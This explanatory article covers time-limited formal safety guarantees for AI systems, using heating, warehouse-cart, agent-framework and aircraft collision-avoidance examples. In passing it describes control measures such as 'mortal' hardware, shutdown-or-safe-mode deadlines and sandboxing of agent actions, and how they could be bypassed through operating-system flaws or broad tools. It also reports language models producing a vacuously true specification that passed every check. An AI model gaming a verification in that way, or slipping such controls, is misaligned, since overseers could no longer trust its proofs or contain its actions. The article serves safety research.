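# How Long a Safety Guarantee for an AI System Can Last, and Whether a Short One Is Useful

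## Safety guarantees with a time limit

A formal safety guarantee for an AI system is a mathematical proof that the system will not cause a stated kind of harm, or that the chance of such harm stays below a stated figure. Engineers have produced such proofs for some aircraft controllers and some medical software. They are much harder to produce for an AI system that acts by itself in a messy environment, but shortening the time the proof must cover can make the work easier. The guarantee might then cover only the next ten seconds of a car's driving, or the next two hours of a warehouse's operation. The guarantee period is the time, or the number of steps, for which a safety claim has been established. Technical papers mostly call it the "time horizon".

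### Proofs and tests

Developers of AI systems rely mainly on tests. In an evaluation, they give a model a fixed set of prompts, sample its answers and count the unsafe ones. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst outputs they can. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a British research programme on mathematical safety guarantees, argues that such tests can give good evidence of a fault, but that finding none gives little confidence, because users will try prompts outside the test set and build the model into larger programs that nobody has tested. Dalrymple would prefer a limit on the probability of harm that holds for every plausible starting condition of the deployment. There are infinitely many of these, so sampling can't check them all, but a proof can cover them, just as a proof in school geometry about the angles of a triangle applies to every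 triangle.

Tests can give a numerical estimate of how often a system fails. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), if a driverless car covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in, one may conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles under the same conditions. That inference is weaker than it sounds, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has about a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. The estimate also stops applying if conditions change, and human drivers may well become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them. Tampering is even harder for testers to deal with, because an attacker can plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find for anyone who does not already know it.

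A proof is limited in a different way, because it covers only what has been described mathematically. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool named PropCheck to prove that the onboard software would not fail through flaws in its own code. Their proof did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer that ran the code. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even a perfect software proof would not reduce the other 80 percent. Extending the guarantee to the landing would require a mathematical description of how the landing works.

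### World model, safety specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches that combine an explicit world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings. The safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves or bounds the system's compliance with the specification, relative to the world model.

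For example, suppose an AI system controls the heating in a house (the figures are invented). The world model contains three facts: the air outside will not fall below −10 °C; with the boiler off, the house loses at most 1.5 °C an hour, even with the windows open; and with the boiler at full power, it gains at most 3 °C an hour. The safety specification requires the indoor temperature to stay between 8 °C and 30 °C, so that pipes do not freeze and nobody overheats. It is now 14 °C indoors. The verifier calculates that after *t* hours the temperature must be between 14 − 1.5*t* and 14 + 3*t*. The lower bound reaches 8 °C after four hours and the upper bound reaches 30 °C after five hours and twenty minutes, so the house is safe for the next four hours whatever the AI system does with the boiler.

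The proof does not require looking inside the AI system, so it has to allow for unreasonable behaviour, such as running the boiler at full power in a room that is already at 25 °C. A model that includes everything that can happen, and possibly more, is called a sound over-approximation. Its predictions may be vague, but they are not wrong. The proof fails after four hours, although the house may still be comfortable. A longer guarantee requires knowing something about how the system chooses its actions, which is hard to find out if the system is a large neural network.

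Formally, a world model *m* takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system will observe and the world's next state. A policy π is the rule the system uses to pick its actions. A safety specification φ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number φ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1. For the house, that number could be the probability that the temperature ever leaves its range. The verifier computes or bounds the number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in the permitted range.

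The world model returns a *set* of distributions because nobody has a trustworthy probability for some events, such as whether a guest will leave a window open all night. The modeller can list both possibilities without weighting them, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds under each. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour in general this way, since a model of people that was both accurate and easy to inspect would itself be close to an artificial general intelligence.

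Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by how much they establish, from level 0, with no quantitative result, through ad hoc testing and automated searches for failures, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. They require at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. At that level, the verifier can at least report how much of the range of possible situations it has not yet covered. At level 9, the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, is guaranteed to be no higher than the figure the verifier gives.

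A guarantee "relative to the world model" depends on that model's accuracy. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the framework only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world and that a world model makes them explicit. That is true, and it helps an outside reviewer, but an explicit assumption can still be false. For example, a night of −18 °C would void the four-hour proof.

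The British programme, funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has changed course since 2024. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the second version of the programme's thesis, attributes the change to AI capabilities advancing faster than expected and to timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" becoming less likely. The programme moved £18m from machine learning work into tools for building models and checking proofs. Its applied work now concentrates on cybersecurity, with £22m for eight projects, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA also dropped a planned call for applications in cyber-physical systems, such as electricity grids, where software controls physical equipment. Evidence on how well time-limited guarantees work in such systems will therefore have to come largely from elsewhere.

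### Deploying for a limited period

Engineers in older fields state safety figures per unit of time. About a quarter of the bridges that Americans built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with a later failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. A bridge with a 0.4 percent chance of ever failing would be much safer than one with a 0.4 percent chance of failing each decade. Likewise, a safety guarantee for an AI system that states no period is either a claim about all future time or incomplete.

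Dalrymple and colleagues allow for both unlimited and limited deployment. In an unlimited deployment, the AI system operates by itself indefinitely, and the proof has to hold for as long as it runs. In a limited deployment, the operator runs the system for a finite period, and the verifier has to establish before the period ends that the system may continue. If verification fails or never happens, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode, a restricted way of running in which it can remain without causing harm. The proposal is one paragraph long and does not specify how long the period should be.

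Operators usually let software run until somebody finds a reason to stop it, but a system with a time-limited guarantee stops unless somebody finds sufficient reason to let it continue. If the verifier is slow or can't find a proof, the operator loses some service but the public is no less safe, provided that stopping is itself safe. Often it isn't, as with the controller of a car at speed, so the authors ask for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. Something must also enforce the deadline. Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers could fairly soon build AI hardware with a provable time limit, which they call "mortal".

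The paper gives two reasons for shortening the period. One is that the guarantee becomes more reliable. In the house example, a guarantee for the next two hours assumes that the outside air will stay above −10 °C for two hours, which one can nearly confirm from the thermometer and the forecast. A guarantee for the whole winter needs the same assumption to hold every night until spring. The paper expresses this effect with a simple formula. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the system safe for *n* steps relative to that model. One should then believe that the system will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. If ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 99 percent for a hundred steps and about 37 percent for ten thousand.

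The other reason is that a shorter period is easier to verify, because the number of possible futures grows very quickly with time. If the heating system decides every ten minutes whether to turn the boiler on or off, two hours contain twelve decisions and 4,096 possible sequences of them. A day contains 144 decisions and more than 10<sup>43</sup> sequences. Good verifiers use shortcuts to avoid checking each sequence, as in the arithmetic with the upper and lower temperatures, but these shortcuts tend to lose precision as the period grows.

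These benefits are separate. A faster verifier would not stop a world model from going out of date in an afternoon, and a better model may well be so detailed that it slows the verifier down. Shortening the period helps with both problems, but it means repeating the work twelve times a day if each period lasts two hours.

### Three lengths of time that are easy to confuse

The guarantee period is different from the system's planning horizon, which is how far ahead it looks when it chooses its next action, and from the task length, which is how long the whole job takes. The three are easy to confuse, partly because the word "horizon" comes up in discussions of all of them.

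In the heated house example, the task is to keep the house warm for five months, from November to the end of March. The AI system plans a day ahead because it has tomorrow's weather forecast and electricity prices. The operator has chosen a guarantee period of two hours, well under the four that the proof allowed. When the two hours end, an old mechanical thermostat takes over unless the verifier has approved another two. The owner can't work out how long the house is provably safe from knowing that the system plans a day ahead.

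The guarantee period need not be the shortest of the three. A plain thermostat does not look ahead at all, but an engineer might be able to prove that it keeps the house above 8 °C all winter, as long as the weather stays within the model. A system with a short guarantee period can also plan well beyond it. The AI system in the house plans for tomorrow while the proof covers only this afternoon, and it may be cheaper to let the rooms cool now and heat them tonight. The state of the house at the end of the two hours therefore matters a great deal.

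People often measure task length in human working time, which can also be misleading. Ammann cites a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. An AI system may do work that takes humans weeks in far less time. The human estimate is a fair measure of how much the system can do, but an operator cannot use it to work out how many hours a guarantee would have to cover or how many actions the system would take in that time.

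It is hard to make a safety guarantee last. In the house example, the range of possible temperatures widens over time and depends on the weather. An AI system that writes software or deals with people is harder still, because there are no such clear limits on what it can change in an hour. The deployments that people care about run for months, and people disagree about whether short guarantees would help with them. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI hold that even fairly short guarantees would help a great deal. Critics such as Dickson expect, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods, and do not think these will stop the most serious threats.

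To keep the house warm until the end of March, an operator must join 1,812 two-hour guarantees. Each period must begin with the house in a condition from which the verifier can prove the next two hours safe. The previous period's guarantee does not ensure this, because the temperature could stay above 8 °C until four o'clock, as proved, and still be 8.1 °C and falling at that time.

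## Stating what is guaranteed and until when

The two-hour guarantee for the heated house left out the state the house must be in when the two hours end. A complete claim includes this required end state, the property that must hold, the world model, the permitted starting states, the length of the period, the allowed chance of failure, and how long after an action its consequences still count.

### A cart among people

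In this example, whose figures are again invented, an AI system steers a warehouse cart. The cart travels at up to 2 m/s, its controller makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and its brakes slow it at 2 m/s². People walk between the shelves at up to 1.5 m/s and may turn in any direction at any moment. The operator wants to promise that the cart is never moving when it touches a person.

This promise is weaker than "no collisions", which no controller can guarantee because a person can walk into a parked cart. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, call the property passive safety. They write it as *v* ≠ 0 → ‖*p*<sub>r</sub> − *p*<sub>o</sub>‖ > 0, which means that if the robot is moving, its distance from every obstacle is greater than zero. A passively safe robot may still stop where others cannot avoid hitting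 it, so they also define a stricter property, passive friendly safety, under which the robot leaves moving obstacles enough room to brake.

Other properties are possible, including one that allows contact. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that under ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for robots that work beside people, a moving robot may touch someone if the energy it transfers stays below a threshold. A warehouse manager who reads only that a cart is "safe around people" can't tell which of these properties the supplier has proved.

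The permitted starting states depend on how much room the cart needs. Braking from 2 m/s takes one second and one metre. Someone walking towards the cart covers 1.5 m in that second. The person may also come too close just after the controller has made a decision, and the gap can shrink by another 0.35 m in the 0.1 seconds before the next one. The cart therefore needs 2.85 m in total. The general formula in Mitsch and colleagues' proof gives the same figure with the acceleration set to zero, since the cart is already at top speed.

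That distance depends on the accuracy of the world model used to calculate it. *Safe physical HRI* (2019), a study of robot arms working near people, uses a default human walking speed of 1.6 m/s. At that speed the cart would need to keep 2.96 m, which is 11 cm more than the 2.85 m it keeps. The study also adds allowances for how far a body part can reach into the sensors' field before they detect it and for error in the robot's measurement of its own position. The cart's distance includes neither, which amounts to assuming perfect sensors. It is better to state that assumption in the claim so that a reviewer can object to it.

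### Claims with and without a time limit

Where nothing is left to chance, the two forms differ only in the range of *t*:

- Time-bounded: from every permitted starting state, the system is safe at every time *t* from 0 to *T*.
- Unbounded: from every permitted starting state, the system is safe at every time *t* ≥ 0.

For systems with random disturbances, the claim also needs an allowed chance of failure, *p*. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, defines the time-bounded problem in a way that amounts to this:

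P(τ(*x*<sub>0</sub>) ≤ *T*) ≤ *p*, for every *x*<sub>0</sub> in *X*<sub>0</sub>

Here *X*<sub>0</sub> is the set of permitted starting states, and τ(*x*<sub>0</sub>) is the time when a system that started in *x*<sub>0</sub> first leaves the safe set.

The inequality must hold for every starting state separately, a much stronger requirement than holding on average. Suppose a cart is harmless from 99 of 100 starting positions and certain to hit somebody from the other. Its average chance of failure is 1 percent, but its chance from that position is 100 percent, so the cart fails Xue's condition for any *p* below 1.

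The inequality also covers the whole interval. Xue notes that engineers often assess systems that move in discrete steps only at the sampling instants, whereas a continuous-time claim must cover every moment in between. The gap between cart and person can close by 35 cm between two decisions, so the cart could hit and injure someone's heel and be clear again by the next check.

A time limit sometimes makes a claim only slightly stronger. *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) gives an example in which the chance of failure is at most 0.196124 up to time 6 and at most 0.196593 for all time, so removing the limit adds less than 0.0005 to the bound. The method requires an upper bound on the chance of later failures that shrinks exponentially with time. Some systems have no such bound, such as a cart with the same small chance of a brake fault every hour.

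### How long the consequences count

The guarantee period limits when the system may act under the claim, but those actions can cause harm much later. Suppose an AI agent has a one-hour guarantee that no company data will be lost, and after fifty minutes it deletes the only backup of the payroll records. The originals are intact, so the guarantee holds. A month later the disk holding the originals fails and the records are lost, so a guarantee that covered only losses within the hour was of little use.

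The claim therefore needs a separate effect period, the length of time after an action during which its consequences still count. If the guarantee period is *T* and the effect period is *E*, the verifier must consider actions up to time *T* and their consequences up to *T* + *E*. In the payroll example, *T* could remain an hour, but *E* would have to cover the whole time the company might need the backup.

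In their definition of guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues similarly demand that the world model cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification, and over-approximate them where feasible. This requirement protects people from delayed harm only if the specification counts delayed harm. If the specification concerns only data loss within the hour, the disk failure a month later is not relevant to it, and a developer can meet the requirement without modelling the failure.

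A shorter guarantee period leaves the verifier fewer decisions to consider, but the consequences of those decisions last just as long, which reduces the benefit of shortening the period. For an agent that signs contracts or gives medical advice, verifying an hour of actions might require a world model that predicts years ahead.

Researchers trying to train AI agents to avoid side effects have met the same difficulty. A common approach compares the world after the agent's action with the world as it would have been had the agent done nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that making this comparison a fixed number of steps after the action is simple but misses any effect that appears later. Any finite effect period has this weakness, so whoever chooses one should be able to explain why nothing important happens after it ends.

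The comparison also depends on what the agent does next. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) criticises simulations in which the agent takes one action and then does nothing. An agent that jumps in such a simulation cannot plan its landing, so the simulation overstates the harm from jumping. A time-limited guarantee raises the same problem at time *T*. If the system will stop, the verifier has to follow the consequences of stopping, including leaving a job half done. If a simpler controller will take over, the verifier has to include that controller's actions.

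*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes another failure, in which an agent must open a door to do its task and the open door will later cause a vase to break. One common method penalises the agent for opening the door but then treats the open door as normal, so the agent has no incentive to close it. A series of guarantees could fail in the same way. If each period's guarantee starts from the current state of the world and counts only harm from new actions, the broken vase may not be counted in any period. The first period's claim therefore needs an effect period long enough to include the vase breaking.

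The cart is an easy case because the promise covers only a moving cart, so a stopped cart cannot break it. After a decision to keep driving, the cart may travel for 0.1 seconds before it can brake, and braking takes at most one second, so the effect period is 1.1 seconds. The effect period would be much longer for a broader property, such as one that also covered a cart parked across a fire exit.

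### The cart's claim, written well and badly

With a guarantee period of one hour, the full claim is as follows.

| Part of the claim | For the cart |
|---|---|
| Property | Whenever the cart touches a person, its speed is zero. This applies at every instant, including between decisions. |
| World model | No part of the cart moves faster than 2 m/s. The controller decides every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes slow the cart by at least 2 m/s² as soon as it orders them to. People move at no more than 1.5 m/s, in any direction. The sensors report the true distance to the nearest person at every decision. |
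| Starting states | The cart is standing still, or every person is more than 2.85 m away. |
| Guarantee period | 3,600 seconds, which is 36,000 decisions. |
| Effect period | 1.1 seconds after each decision. |
| Allowed chance of failure | Zero, as long as the world model holds. |
| End of the period | The cart brakes at once and stays where it is, unless the operator has approved another period. |

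The allowed chance of failure can be zero because the model contains no probabilities, and the promise must hold wherever people walk. That zero does not cover the chance that somebody runs or that a brake fails, because the model assumes neither happens.

A supplier might instead write in a brochure, "The controller provably avoids collisions with people at every decision for one hour." The supplier could defend this precise-sounding claim with a proof that has most of the following faults.

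The supplier could have assumed that people stand still. Mitsch and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind, called static safety, which is valid for stationary obstacles. The cart would then need only 1.2 m of clear space, but it could hit anyone who walked towards it. The supplier could also have started every run in an empty aisle. If the cart starts at full speed with somebody 80 cm ahead, it cannot stop in time.

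The claim holds only "at every decision", so it would still be true if the cart hit someone between decisions. The brochure also omits what happens when the hour ends. At the final decision, the cart could be travelling at 2 m/s with a person half a metre ahead. Even under full braking, it would hit a stationary person at about 1.4 m/s, slightly slower than a brisk walk, and the claim would still be true because the hour was over.

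Even the full claim permits some unwelcome behaviour. The cart may stop directly in front of someone who is looking at a phone. It may also never leave its charging point, since a cart that never moves satisfies the claim. Mitsch and colleagues address this by separately proving that their safe robots can still reach waypoints and pass through intersections.

### Claims that need no end date

The proof by Mitsch and colleagues has no time limit. Their robot repeats a cycle of deciding and moving any number of times, and they prove that if a suitable condition holds before a cycle, it still holds afterward. For stationary obstacles, the condition is that the distance to the obstacle exceeds the robot's braking distance. A condition that every possible cycle preserves is called an invariant, and if it holds at the start, it holds after any number of cycles.

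For systems that change continuously, engineers can instead use a barrier certificate, which is a function *B* of the system's state. In the version given in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023), *B* is zero or less at every starting state, greater than zero at every unsafe state, and decreasing wherever it equals zero. The system can't reach an unsafe state, however long it runs, because *B* would have to rise through zero, where it can only decrease.

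An invariant still depends on its world model. The mathematics would support a longer claim, but the cart's operator may prefer a one-hour claim because the model's assumptions about brakes, sensors and people need rechecking.

The most useful invariants for AI systems are those that hold whatever the system tries to do. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that proving every plan safe may be intractable for an AI agent that invents its own plans, and recommends enforcing the important rules outside the agent, in a smaller mechanism that people can trust. For example, suppose every attempt to write a file must pass through a short program that rejects any path outside a certain folder. At the start, the agent has written nothing outside the folder, and no later action can change that. One can prove this without knowing anything about the agent's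 plans. In the heated house, by contrast, every extra hour with the boiler off could lower the temperature further, so the proof covered only a limited time.

### Containment Verification

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this idea to an agentic framework, the software layer that turns a language model's outputs into actions. It treats the model as a function that can return any action the framework accepts, in any order. It proves that every resulting effect at the framework's boundary complies with a stated policy at every step, with no limit on the number of steps.

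The proof compares an abstract description of the permitted behaviour with a more detailed description of how the framework operates. Moon and Varshney show that the two start in matching states and that every step of the detailed version corresponds to a step of the abstract one, with the same action and a matching effect. If the abstract version always obeys the policy, the detailed one must too. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

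Their test case is PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework for which they define four kinds of action. The policy permits an agent to read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and run only up to a maximum number of steps. It does not cover writing files, so it differs slightly from the folder rule described above. The maximum is a parameter of the proof, so the same proof works for a limit of ten steps or ten million. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, using between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens in each of four runs. Dafny then checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

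The result does not depend on trusting the language model, but it does depend on trusting the policy, the Dafny verifier and compiler, the correspondence between the formal descriptions and the running software, and the small piece of code that passes the model's chosen actions to the framework. The most demanding assumption is what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which means that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. A fault in the operating system could violate this assumption. They mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let an attacker gain extra privileges. A badly chosen tool can also make the guarantee almost worthless. If the interface includes a general command line, the proof establishes little more than that the agent used it.

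Moon and Varshney also found a valid proof that covered no tool calls. One of their test programs kept a list of the documents it had read, but their specification template had no field for that list. When the language models could see the program's source code, they left the template's list of tool calls empty. The statement "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because none were recorded. The specification passed all three automated quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof. A reviewer should therefore ask for both the proof and an example of an action that the policy would block.

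No such policy can rule out every harm, because it can refer to the type of action, its arguments, the resulting event and the state of the system, but not to whether a message is truthful, deceptive or manipulative. If the approved tools include email, a fraudulent letter to a customer can pass the same checks as an honest one. The theorem also has no effect period. It establishes that each event was permitted when it happened, for as long as the system runs, but it doesn't cover what a permitted payment or message leads to a month later.

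## Finding how far ahead a proof can reach

When no invariant protects a system, as with the temperature in the heated house, the verifier has to work out how far the state could drift and when it could first leave the safe range. The standard method, reachability analysis, uses the world model to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system and its surroundings could be in at a given future moment.

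### Pushing a set of states through time

The verifier starts from a set of states because nobody knows the current state exactly. It applies the world model to the whole set, with every action and disturbance the model allows, to find every state that could follow one step later. These states often form a complicated shape, so the verifier encloses them in a simpler shape, such as a box. If the enclosing set contains no unsafe state, it becomes the starting set for the next step.

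The proof reaches the last step before the box touches an unsafe state. Beyond that step, the verifier can't rule out harm, but the system may still be safe, because the box can include states that the system never enters.

The four-hour calculation for the house was this kind of analysis with one variable, temperature, whose possible range widened by 4.5 °C an hour.

In the warehouse, someone who walks at up to 1.5 m/s in any direction could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 1.5*t* metres after *t* seconds. The area of that circle is 7 m² after one second, 707 m² after ten, and about 25,000 m² after a minute, which is bigger than many warehouses. The person really could be at any of those points, so a better verifier would not make the circle smaller. Only more information would, such as a new sensor reading or the location of a wall.

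### Growth that comes from the method

The enclosure can also grow when the real uncertainty does not. Suppose a weight bounces on a frictionless spring. On a plot of its position against its velocity, in suitable units, its state moves around a circle at a steady rate. A square of possible states turns with it and stays the same size.

A verifier that can only store upright boxes overestimates the set of reachable states by more at each step, which engineers call the wrapping effect. When the square has turned by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides 1.41 times as long. The verifier must treat that whole box as possible, including four corners that the weight cannot reach, and turn it by another 45 degrees. After eight steps, the weight has completed one bounce and the true set is back where it started, but the verifier's box has sides 16 times as long as they should be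 and 256 times the area.

Shorter steps make the overestimate worse. With one-degree steps, the verifier adds less slack at each step but takes 360 of them, so the sides end up about 480 times too long.

The solution is a shape that can turn with the set. For linear systems such as the spring, a tilted box or another flat-sided shape can follow the true set exactly. In a nonlinear system, straight edges become curved, so the verifier usually has to add some slack at every step. Recent tools use more flexible shapes described by polynomials, which fit more closely but take longer to compute. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) describes getting tight bounds in an acceptable computing time as a key challenge for systems with neural network controllers.

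### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is *e*<sub>0</sub>, the error after time *t* is roughly *e*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>λ*t*</sup>, where λ is a growth rate known as the Lyapunov exponent. Setting this equal to the largest error one can tolerate and solving for time gives

*T* = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

Because reach depends on the logarithm of the initial error, better measurement extends it only slowly. Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, so that λ is about 0.35 per day, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 5 °C (these figures are invented). An initial error of 0.1 °C gives a reach of 11.3 days. Instruments ten times as accurate extend the reach to 17.9 days, and instruments a hundred times as accurate extend it to 24.6 days. Each tenfold improvement adds the same 6.6 days,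 which is ln(10)/λ. A reach of sixty days would require an initial error below five billionths of a degree.

Even this formula overestimates how far ahead a guarantee can reach. The Lyapunov exponent is a long-run average growth rate, and errors may grow much faster in some states than in others. A proof has to allow for the fastest growth that could occur. It also has to allow for any errors in the world model, which grow in the same way once they enter the calculation.

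Meteorologists have long put the limit for useful day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks. Errors in small features of the atmosphere, such as single clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, so in practice each improvement in measurement extends forecasts by less than the one before.

Machine-learned weather models have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, until its forecasts for 2020 best matched the weather that followed. Errors at ten days fell by 86 percent on average, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond thirty days. Nobody could make such a forecast in advance, because the adjustment requires knowing the weather that followed. When Vonich and Hakim gave the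 adjusted starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at only 21 percent, at four days. Part of GraphCast's improvement therefore probably came from compensating for its own faults.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that Pangu-Weather, a learned model, did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors that physics-based models show. A verifier using such a model as its world model could greatly overestimate how far ahead a proof about the real atmosphere can reach.

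A safety guarantee often needs only a limit on the weather, not a forecast. Nobody can predict the temperature outside the house on a given night in February, but the coldest night on record is a reasonable basis for a limit that holds all winter. If the heating can handle that temperature, chaos in the atmosphere does not shorten the guarantee.

### Feedback can remove the limit

Many controllers are designed to reduce errors. Suppose the warehouse cart follows a painted line and starts at most 2 cm away from it. At each decision the cart steers back towards the line, and then an uneven floor pushes it up to 1 cm further off. How far the cart can stray depends on how much of its previous deviation remains after each decision.

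| Share of the old deviation that remains | Largest deviation after 10 decisions | After 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 cm | 2 cm |
| 100 percent | 12 cm | 1.02 m |
| 103 percent | 14 cm | 6.5 m |

If half the deviation remains after each decision, a cart that is 2 cm off the line moves back to 1 cm, and the floor can push it out to 2 cm again but no further. "At most 2 cm from the line" is then an invariant, so the proof has no time limit. A controller that overcorrects and leaves 103 percent of the deviation is 6.5 m out after a hundred decisions, but it looks almost as good after ten, so a short test might not reveal the difference.

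The verifier can use the feedback to narrow its range only if it tracks how each correction depends on the deviation. If the deviation is between −2 and 2 cm, the correction is between −1 and 1 cm, always in the opposite direction. If the verifier stores only these two ranges, it must allow for a cart that is 2 cm to the left and steers another centimetre left. It then reports a range of ±3 cm when the true range is ±1 cm. After ten decisions, even on a perfectly smooth floor, it would report ±115 cm for a cart that is within 0.002 cm of the line.

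A time-limited calculation can be extended indefinitely if the enclosure after some number of steps fits entirely inside the starting set and every enclosure on the way was safe, because the same calculation then applies again from there. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes another method. The verifier can replace the system with a discrete abstraction, a simplified description made of separate states, and reason about endless operation within it rather than follow the control loop step by step for a limited time.

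### What a longer period costs to compute

A verifier that follows every possible choice separately soon has too many cases to check. The heating system's boiler decisions already gave 4,096 sequences in two hours, and people in the loop add more choices. An example is VerticalCAS, a test problem in an annual friendly competition between verification tools (latest results in Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The system advises a pilot every second to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The pilot may respond to each piece of advice with up to three different accelerations, so ten seconds can contain as many as 59,049 sequences.

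The organisers let tools that cannot handle every acceleration the pilot might choose assume that the pilot always picks the middle one, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, the tools CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved safety under the first assumption and found a violation under the second. Relying on those safety proofs therefore means trusting pilots to choose the middle acceleration.

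The verifier can avoid this explosion by merging all the cases into one enclosure at each step, but this brings back the slack. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the same dilemma for neural network controllers. One family of tools encodes the network and the physics exactly enough to reason about them together, but does not scale to large networks. The other passes sets forward from step to step and loses too much precision.

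The first family gets so slow over longer periods because it relies on unrolling. To verify *T* steps together, the tool chains *T* copies of the controller and the physics into one large calculation. In one competition problem, a robot drives round an obstacle using a network with 128 hidden neurons and makes 30 decisions, so the unrolled version has 3,840 hidden neurons. Each neuron either outputs zero or passes its input on, depending on the input. In the worst case the verifier would have to consider 2<sup>3840</sup> combinations of these two modes, although many neurons stay in one mode for every input being checked, so the verifier doesn't need to consider both.

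CLIPPER, a method from Akinwande and colleagues, first calculates upper and lower bounds over the entire unrolled system, which takes little compute. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem, either by dividing the range of one of the states or by fixing one neuron in each of its modes. It then bounds the parts in parallel on graphics processors, and finishes when it has verified every part or found a real violation. Because it treats all the steps as one calculation, it preserves the connection between a deviation and the correction that follows. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools. Their world model moves in discrete steps, so the result does not cover the moments between decisions.

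Tools that pass sets forward can also split the starting set into smaller boxes and verify each one. For a small drone with six uncertain starting values, CROWN-Reach split the ranges of three into eight parts each and a fourth into two, which made 1,024 boxes. Splitting all six ranges into eight would have made 262,144.

The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the period. Suppose errors in six variables all double every second, and the proof works only if the final box is narrower than some fixed width. Each additional second then halves the permitted width of the starting boxes in every direction, so the verifier needs 64 times as many. Ten more seconds would multiply the number by about 10<sup>18</sup>. If feedback shrinks the errors instead, the verifier only has to compute a few more steps for each additional second.

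### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype chose manoeuvres from a huge table, which developers compressed about a thousandfold into 45 small neural networks. Every second, the networks advise the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to do nothing. They became a favourite test case for verification researchers, but most of the proofs covered only a single output. For example, a proof might show that the network commands a turn when another aircraft is approaching from straight ahead, but not that the two aircraft will miss each other.

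Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They worked backwards from a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. For each such state, they computed every state that could have led to it one second earlier, kept those in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the later state, and repeated the procedure. If the search ran out of earlier states, that collision was impossible. If it reached a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's operating range, it had found a path from a normal start to a collision.

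To make this tractable, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. A network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, so the verifier can run it on each one, whatever the network's size or design. The proof therefore applies only to a system that rounds its inputs.

The first attempt was to prove safety for all permitted speeds, which meant checking 1,267,200 groups of collision states. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and such cases also ended in collision when replayed on the original networks, without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the system turned it back in. Another collision took 159 seconds to develop, so a forward analysis limited to the first two minutes would have missed it.

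The rounded system was safe when its own aircraft was restricted to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It has no time limit because the backward search continued until no earlier states remained. However, lowering the speed range to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second revealed a collision in the original system at 964.1, not far below the proven range.

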